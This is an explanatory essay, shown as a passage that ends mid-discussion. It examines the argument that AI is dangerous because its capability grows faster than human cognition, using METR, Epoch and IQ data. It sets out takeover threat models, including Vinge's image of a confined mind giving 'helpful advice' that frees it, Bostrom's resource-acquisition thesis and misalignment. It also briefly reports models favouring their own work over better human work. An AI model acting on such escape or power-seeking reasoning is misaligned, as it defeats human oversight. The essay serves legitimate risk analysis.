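# Does AI Become Dangerous Because Its Capability Grows Faster Than Human Cognition?

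## What is the argument, and what does it leave unstated?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. People have warned about its dangers since the earliest computers. One of the most common warnings is that machines are getting smarter quickly while human brains are hardly changing, so people will sooner or later lose control of events to the machines they built.

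The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of this warning in December 2014. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he found simple AI, such as the word prediction in his speech software, very useful, but feared a machine that could match or surpass people. He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and "humans, who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

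Hawking also put numbers on the comparison, in remarks to the Financial Times that appear in the Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. He said genetic engineering would take about 18 years to show any benefit in people, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. Twelve doublings in 18 years would multiply speed and memory about 4,000 times. But Hawking moved straight from growth in speed and memory to the risk that computers "develop intelligence and take over". He also used the slowest human baseline, genetic change, and left out schools, libraries and the computers people already use to think with.

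The BBC published Hawking's warning alongside a dissent from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full artificial intelligence within a few decades, but he thought people would stay in charge of it for a good while. He also thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them. He disagreed with Hawking about the consequences of AI's growth but hardly about the growth itself.

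### Models and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often many billions. The numbers start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the program on examples or tasks, scores the output against what the developers want, and slightly adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have improved the score. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, AI Impacts' catalogue of arguments and objections, points out that developers who make systems this way do not understand the resulting mechanisms. The most familiar models take in text and produce more text, one fragment at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

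An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. The software gives the model a person's goal, carries out the action the model's output specifies (run this program, search for that page, send this message), returns the result to the model, and repeats until the job is finished or someone stops it. Developers deployed many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

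A finished AI model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so it does not normally develop as a child does. "AI is improving" mostly means that companies have trained and released a series of better models, each of which somebody decided to build. The machine Hawking described, which redesigns itself, belongs to a later stage in which AI systems build the new models.

### From Good to Bostrom

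The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of self-redesign half a century before Hawking's interview, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So the ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion", a rapid escalation of capability as AI systems design better AI systems. (Whether such a process would speed up or peter out is a question about the mathematics of self-improvement.)

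Later writers have tended to omit two details. Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it proved "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quoted the passage in *The Singularity* (2010), a philosophical analysis of the argument, but stopped just before that condition. Good also opened his article by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He held the premise about growth in about as strong a form as anyone has, and concluded that people should hurry. For Good, the outcome depended on the machine's aims. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that the explosion might end in Utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

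In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) thought Good had missed the most disturbing part, which was that a machine like Good's would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He explained how fast the change would come by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same trials at far higher speed would open a comparable gap, in a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

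Vinge gave reasons to expect a loss of control. If you were locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you do, he argued, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought building rules into the machine would work no better than confining it, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. Even so, he did not think the outcome was settled, since people would still choose the starting conditions.

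Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) shifted the emphasis from how fast AI capability grows to the level it reaches. He argued that humans owe their dominant position to a few capabilities that other animals' brains lack, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. A machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence, he reasoned, could likewise become extremely powerful, possibly beyond human control. "Superintelligence" here means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* lists three supporting theses, none of which concerns how quickly a machine becomes superintelligent: a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resource on Earth under its control, high ability is compatible with almost any final goal, and very different goals give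 a machine similar reasons to do certain things, such as acquiring resources.

Hawking addressed the same gap in 2015. He told a London conference that computers would overtake humans within a century, and that people would then have to make sure the machines "have goals aligned with ours" (quoted in *Stephen Hawking on A.I.*). He had not mentioned this condition in his December 2014 interview.

### The argument in five steps

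With the missing parts put back, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI capability grows faster than human cognition.
2. The growth continues until AI far exceeds people.
3. Greater intelligence gives control over outcomes.
4. AI in control would act against human interests.
5. People could not correct this in time.

Therefore, advanced AI is inherently dangerous.

These steps are different kinds of claims, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the next. Step 1 is about rates, and measurement could in principle settle it. Step 2 is a forecast about a level, which a growth rate alone does not determine. A two-year-old grows faster than her father, but that doesn't tell us how tall she will be. Step 3 is about power, the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition. It also switches from capability, which means what a system can do on tasks, to intelligence,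 a general ability to learn, reason and reach goals across many kinds of tasks. Someone who has measured a rise in capability still needs to give a reason to believe that intelligence has risen too. Step 4 assumes misalignment, meaning that AI systems pursue aims their developers or users did not intend and would reject. Step 5 is about how much warning people would get, and whether they could still act on it.

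In his formal version of the argument, Chalmers called human-level machine intelligence AI, anything above the cleverest human AI+, and anything as far above that human as the human is above a mouse AI++. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that, all "absent defeaters" such as disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, or active prevention. The conclusion is that there will be AI++, so growth alone supports only step 2. Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty, and an end to the human race among the possible consequences. He also noted that the argument assumes there is such a property as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems.

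The steps form a chain, so moderate doubts add up. A reader who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion a probability of about 33%. That would still be alarming, but it falls well short of showing that AI is "inherently" dangerous. The word "inherently" also adds a further claim, because danger could come from how people design and use a technology, and so be avoidable.

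### Chess engines

Steps 1 and 2 have already come true in chess. According to TechSpot, Stockfish, a leading chess program, plays at a rating of around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player in history. Under the standard rating formula, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the rating difference. A gap of 800 gives 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. This figure is rough because engines and people are rated in largely separate pools, but nobody disputes that the engine is stronger.

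The chess engine Stockfish threatens nobody. People still compete under rules that ban engines during games, and Magnus Carlsen won Norway Chess in 2025. But engines have changed the human game considerably. Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that an engine has checked. Top players draw more often than they used to, and all 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn. Carlsen has since moved towards faster games and a format with randomised starting positions, where memorised lines are of little use. Players now rely on engines for much of their judgement about openings, but they still decide what to play and when to switch the engine off.

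An obvious reply is that a chess engine is narrow. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) wrote that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, might be the best chess player on Earth but was "unable to do anything else". A system with Stockfish's margin over people in engineering, persuasion and military planning would pose a very different risk. This is a good reply, but it gives up the popular form of the argument, because the danger now comes from the system's breadth of ability and reach into the world rather than from how fast its capability grows.

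Chess also has a ceiling. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, estimates that ratings will top out near 4000, reasoning that perfect play leads to a draw, so a strong enough player cannot be beaten however fast the opponent's hardware. Hutter made the point with noughts and crosses, where speeding up the players without limit would never make their play cleverer. It is hard to say whether the real world has a similar ceiling. Hutter thought the world vastly richer than chess and saw no good reason to place humans near the top of the scale.

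### Three meanings of "faster"

People who say AI is faster than humans may mean that it thinks faster, improves faster, or makes the world change faster.

Thinking faster means taking less time to do the same work. Digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book. Improving faster means that AI systems gain more ability each year than people do. A pocket calculator is faster than a person but doesn't improve. Vinge doubted that speed amounts to much without a better mind, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to one human insight. Chalmers likewise treated an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as logically independent, though he thought they would work well together. Hutter added that if an agent and its surroundings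 speed up equally, nothing changes between them, so any advantage must come from a difference in their speeds.

The third meaning is about society as a whole, where AI could bring new technologies, weapons and ways of doing business at shorter intervals. This could happen even if models stopped improving, because more firms and armies would adopt the existing ones. A more capable model that nobody used would not have this effect. Bostrom (2009), in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, suggested that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, better machines should speed up development in every field. If experiments, factories and legislation are more of a limit, the effect will be weaker.

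Hawking shifts between these meanings. He cites growth in computers' speed, treats it as growth in intelligence, and ends with a change in who runs the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion, complained of the same habit in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One school of thought held that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive. Another held that smarter-than-human AI would break those curves by improving itself. The two views support each other in their moderate forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who uses a smooth curve to predict when AI will arrive cannot also extend that curve past the explosion.

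### Being outmatched and being outpaced

AI Impacts distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI systems, meaning that they could no longer correct, stop or redirect what the systems do. In one, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people hand most decisions over to it, and they lose control of the future, perhaps without any fight. AI Impacts records the objection that people already own software far superior to themselves, such as chess programs, and do not generally lose power to it.

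The other route is that AI outpaces people. Voters, parliaments and generals all need time to make meaningful choices, and events could come to move too fast to allow it. The objection is that the human pace is not fixed, because AI could also speed up how people deliberate and take part.

Either route can occur without the other. An AI that took three centuries to surpass human ability would outmatch people without ever rushing them. People could also be outpaced by many mediocre programs that act in milliseconds but are no cleverer than any person. The five steps describe the first case. The second needs only a version of step 5, not superintelligence or a hostile aim, so an objection that defeats steps 2 to 4 may not defeat it.

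AI researcher Mark Bishop answered Hawking in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. He argued on philosophical grounds that computers would never reproduce all human mental faculties. He feared autonomous weapons for that reason, because poorly designed systems set against each other with no human in between could escalate a dangerous situation into a catastrophe.

The routes can also converge. In The Conversation, David Dowe responded to Hawking by recalling a 1967 warning from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff expected researchers to go from having no practical experience with a seriously intelligent machine to having a very intelligent one within a month or so, and to face the dangers of their inexperience.

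## Is AI capability growing faster than human cognition?

The two best-known measures of AI capability have both risen steeply since 2023. Human intelligence test scores rose slowly through the twentieth century and have since stalled or fallen in several countries. On a plain reading, step 1 of the argument is true. It is much less clear how much faster AI is improving, on what kinds of work and compared with whom, because no instrument measures people and machines on one scale.

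### METR's time horizon

The most widely shared chart of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. Its vertical axis shows the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs.

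The measurement starts with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people finish in one hour and four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

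P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and a sets how sharply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If a is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon has a two-thirds chance at a two-hour task and a one-third chance at an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. On tasks as long as its horizon, an agent's chance of success varies from task to task rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed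 results on the rest.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. The time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, it would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 a year, so the estimate of annual growth varies nearly fivefold depending on the starting year.

The individual data points are also uncertain. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR's new task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). One METR researcher said the group meant it when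 it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

The noise comes from the method. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on which the agent fails, and it was running out of them. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR published a further update on November 20, 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models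 did worse where the work called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Does the chart describe real work?

Critics of the chart mostly object to its tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human sample is small and biased. METR concedes much of the first point, acknowledging that its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely punish mistakes. The people it times also know little about the project beforehand, so METR recommends treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

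Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar, since most employers couldn't leave a program unsupervised if it failed every other job. He also notes that the Mythos model that exceeded the top of METR's chart was close to the existing trend on a broader index of capability.

Step 1 is about how fast AI's time horizon grows, while most of these complaints are about how long it is. If AI agents' horizon for messy work were only a tenth of their horizon for the clean tasks METR uses, but doubled just as often, the growth rate would be the same. METR answers the 50% objection by noting that the horizon at 80% success is shorter but follows a very similar trend. It has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ in length.

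The more damaging criticism is that the growth rates themselves differ between METR's tasks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI released about its own staff's use of AI. He argues that the length of real internal tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The data cover only four months at one company. But if the pattern holds, METR's doubling times apply to well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and AI capability at other work is growing more slowly, by an unknown amount.

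### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. A single benchmark is of little use for comparing models over several years, because early models score near zero if the test is hard and later models score near 100% if it is easy. The index links easy tests to hard ones using the scores of models that have taken both.

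Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a long critique of AI measurement, sets out the equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit below that difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Epoch's software finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the table of scores.

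Epoch's capability scores use an arbitrary scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Under an earlier convention, GPT-5 scored 2.7. A score of 150 therefore does not mean that a model is 50% more capable than one that scores 100, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen linearly by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. (A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers.) Non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. The record therefore came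 roughly five months earlier than the trend line predicted, but it is still just about consistent with steady growth.

### Exponential or linear?

One of these measures rises at an increasing rate and the other at a constant rate, so they can hardly both show how "intelligence" grows. Five models measured on both scales show how the two are related. The time horizons are METR's January 2026 estimates.

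| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 141.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 150.0 |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about six and a half times while the ECI rose by 24 points, or about 3.7 points per doubling. At that rate, an ECI gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every 95 days, close to the 89 days that METR measured from 2024. The exponential growth in the horizon and the linear growth in the ECI therefore describe much the same progress. METR's chart also shows a straight line on its usual logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height.

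Lewis argues that there is no reason to treat either drawing as the true one. If the time horizon were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from 293 minutes to 719 on METR's later estimates, would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same step was 5 points. He explains the exponential by arguing that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. A child takes minutes to do a sum that an adult does at once, and an adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers in an afternoon. Nobody would conclude that the student is thousands of times more intelligent. If Lewis is right, the curve steepens mostly because people need disproportionately more time for harder tasks.

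The length of task AI can complete still matters, because employers pay for hours of skilled work. A program that can do day-long jobs is worth much more to them than one that can only do ten-minute jobs. The claim that this length is growing exponentially is meaningful and, for METR's tasks, well supported, but it does not mean that AI's intelligence is growing exponentially.

Even task length is not quite a uniform scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, they hardly get harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed that easy stretch between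 GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the measured growth in those two years was easier to achieve than the growth that followed.

A third scale, perplexity, shows a different pattern. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its models over the years. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reads them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. Over the same flat period, the ECI rose by 27 points. Perplexity misses the later stages of training, where OpenAI made most of its progress in those years. Someone who had only the perplexity figures in 2025 might therefore have thought that AI had stopped improving.

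Some definitions of intelligence also prevent it from growing exponentially for long. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scored an agent by the reward it can expect across all environments a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. They capped the total reward in each environment, so the score has a ceiling. If an agent halves its distance from that ceiling every year, its score levels off, but one divided by the distance doubles every year. Whether the agent's growth is exponential therefore depends on which of these two measures is used.

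Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the choice of scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The paper did not find strong evidence of acceleration in the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

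Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration may come from changes in the tests. The number of benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning rose sharply at about the time reasoning models arrived, and these newer tests separate models more sharply than the older ones. METR's tasks also change, from brief software actions to longer projects, near the point where its trend line bends. The measures may therefore agree on an acceleration because they share this flaw. WeirdML's results fit both explanations, because it is a single test that did not change and it also covers a kind of work that developers had not focused on.

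None of this undermines the claim that AI is improving, because rescaling can change the shape of a curve but can't turn a rise into a fall. Rescaling also can't change who is ahead, so we can compare AI with people without a common unit. If AI did worse than skilled people at a task in 2023 and does better now, then AI has gained more than people at that task, on every scale that keeps the order. Step 1 is safest in this form, but it then has to be checked one task at a time, and the totals depend on which tasks a person thinks matter.

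### Is there one thing to be ahead in?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, thought this comparison was mistaken. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic. Kelly described many kinds of thinking, each with its own mix of strengths, and expected AI to add new kinds rather than surpass people on a single scale.

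The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that Kelly's conclusion does not follow, because a machine could exceed people on every dimension of intelligence that matters and would then be smarter by Kelly's own standard. Russell added that if "smarter than humans" means nothing, then neither does "smarter than gorillas", and gorillas would have nothing to fear from us.

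Russell is right that a machine could be ahead of humans on every dimension of intelligence, however many there are. But step 1 is a claim about the machines people are building now, and Kelly's objection still has force against that claim, because a rise in average ability can hide abilities that have barely improved.

Test results give each of them some support. Lewis notes that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, just as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, so a single index can summarise either group tolerably well. But the two indexes line up poorly with each other. Models look strange on tests designed for people, as people would on a test designed for models. Lewis illustrates this with an imagined bat scientist who judges humans to have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

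### From the Riemann hypothesis to an ordinary day's work

The high point of AI capability so far is in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Generations of the world's best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach, but by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The blogger thezvi records in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

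Three days before the proof appeared, Epoch AI reported much weaker performance in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and were poor at picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

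The same test shows that a single index can miss large differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the ECI, but on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the required standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

A model can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short as a research assistant, probably largely because proofs are easier to check than research reports. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best where a computer can score each attempt immediately. A computer can check whether a Lean proof is valid or a program passes its tests, but no such check exists for whether a report picked out the most important finding. Epoch AI gives the same reason for caution about its evidence of acceleration, which comes almost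 entirely from programming and mathematics.

The gap between AI and human ability has narrowed, and it now lies in different places. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition. When he asked it to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console, it worked out how to control the keys from existing software and wrote six games. It still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, but he finds its weaknesses harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or fabrications.

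This unevenness matters for step 1 because the argument depends on growth in the abilities that would give a machine control over events. Skill at proving theorems may be a poor guide to those abilities. Planning a campaign, judging whom to trust and noticing that a project has gone wrong are closer to the work where Epoch's staff found that the models fell short. AI is improving at such work too, but nobody has measured the rate well.

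### How fast are people improving?

Intelligence quotient (IQ) scores are the best long record of human cognition. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and they periodically test a new sample of people to reset the average. When psychologists gave old tests to the new samples, the average score was well above 100. The political scientist James Flynn documented this pattern, now called the Flynn effect, across 14 countries in 1987. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined studies from 31 countries and estimated that scores rose about 2.8 points a decade. Gains were larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary and general knowledge.

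This is much faster than evolution. At this rate, better schooling, nutrition, health and other changes in how people live would raise the average score by about 5 points in the 18 years that Hawking allowed for genetic engineering to show any benefit.

More recently, the gains in intelligence test scores have stopped in several countries and reversed in some. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg examined the scores of Norwegian men called up for military service. Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so the national average did not fall merely because different families were having children. This points to an environmental cause, which means the decline may not be permanent.

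IQ has the same problem of scale as the ECI. A gain of 3 points is a fifth of a standard deviation because test makers defined it that way, and IQ points can't be converted into ECI points. Flynn himself doubted that the rise in IQ scores reflected a rise in intelligence. Scores in the Netherlands had risen by 20 points in a single generation, and he reasoned that if real intelligence had risen that much, people would have noticed a cultural renaissance, but nobody had. Anyone who accepts his argument should be wary of treating a rise in benchmark scores as a rise in machine intelligence. However, AI has also produced visible results outside the tests, including the Riemann proof.

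Another figure often cited in this debate is 10 bits per second, an estimate of how much information people's behaviour carries. It comes from Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister reached similar figures for people solving Rubik's cubes, memorising numbers and playing video games. They were interested in why these rates are so low when the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

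The estimate measures the speed of thought and action, not improvement. By the same method, a chatbot that writes 20 words a second produces about 100 bits per second, regardless of the quality of its sentences. The number also does not reflect the importance of the bits. The answer to "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" is a single bit, and mathematicians have worked on it for 167 years. The estimate also leaves out most of the brain's automatic work, such as keeping a person upright.

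### Which people?

So far the human side of the comparison has been one person working alone. Change that and the answer changes, sometimes by a lot.

Estimates of AI capability can differ tenfold depending on which individuals the AI is compared with. Lewis mentions that METR gave outside contractors maintenance tasks on its own code, and that its engineers did the same tasks about ten times as fast because they already knew the code. If an AI matches a contractor on a task that takes two hours, the same task would take one of those engineers about 12 minutes. As with the earlier objections, comparing AI with the faster engineers lowers its estimated capability but doesn't necessarily change the growth rate.

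People with AI tools are a different baseline, because their ability rises whenever the tools improve. A programmer who uses Claude can do at least what Claude can do alone, if the programmer can tell when to accept or reject its work. For such a person, the gap does not open up in the way Hawking described. Pairs of a person and an AI have produced the Riemann proof and most of the impressive results of 2026. But the condition that the person can judge the AI's work is hard to meet. If the tool becomes so good that its user can no longer do this, the pair still improves, but the person contributes less and less.

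Anthropic's own staff provide some numbers. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Employees who used the company's best unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company as a whole did not speed up by anything like that much. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence, partly because people gave it with little thought in informal polls, and partly because speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up a company. (Whether this kind of help makes AI progress feed on itself is a question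 about AI that does AI research.)

The difference between 12 and 1.9 roughly illustrates the effect of moving the baseline from a person to an institution. An institution's work includes waiting for experiments, sharing scarce computers, and agreeing on what to do next. Faster individuals do not remove those delays. But institutions have always done things that no member could do alone, and they improve without anyone's brain changing. The mathematicians who tackled the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 were no cleverer by nature than those of 1859, but they and Claude drew on another 167 years of published mathematics.

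No benchmark compares AI with a whole company, a ministry or a scientific field, so there is no growth rate to quote. The comparison also makes little sense for a software company that runs on AI agents, since the company is improving partly because AI is. It is easier to make for a parliament or a court that has hardly adopted AI. Its procedures may take years to change, while the best ECI score rises by 14 points every year.

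## Does faster growth tell us when AI will overtake people?

One quantity can grow faster than another forever without catching up. Suppose A starts at 40 and B at 100. In the first year A gains 20 and B gains 2, and each year after that they gain half as much as the year before. A goes from 40 to 60, 70, 75 and 77.5, while B goes from 100 to 102, 103, 103.5 and 103.75. A always gains ten times as much as B, and its percentage growth is higher too, but it never reaches 80.

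AI capability could keep growing faster than human cognition without AI ever overtaking people. To predict when AI will overtake people, a forecaster needs a growth rate, a starting level, a threshold that counts as overtaking, and a reason to expect the growth rate to hold until then. A chart showing rapid growth provides only the growth rate and perhaps the starting level.

### From 12 hours to a work-year

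METR's time horizon is convenient for working out a date, because its unit is hours of expert work and people can easily picture a threshold in hours. If the horizon grows exponentially, the waiting time is

T = d × log₂(threshold / start)

where d is the doubling time and the logarithm counts the doublings needed. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A work-month is 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. METR's three doubling times give these dates:

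| Doubling time | Period of the trend | Work-month | Work-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | since 2024 | January 2027 | late 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | early 2028 | early 2030 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to the same two thresholds. Its dates assume the trend continues, and the paper warns against reading them as a forecast of when AI will replace products.

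The starting level is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it would reach a work-year in November 2027 starting from 66 hours, and in March 2029 starting from 5. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 estimates, noticed that the model's 80% horizon lay on the existing trend while its 50% horizon, 12 hours, was above it. That suggests noise had inflated the 50% estimate.

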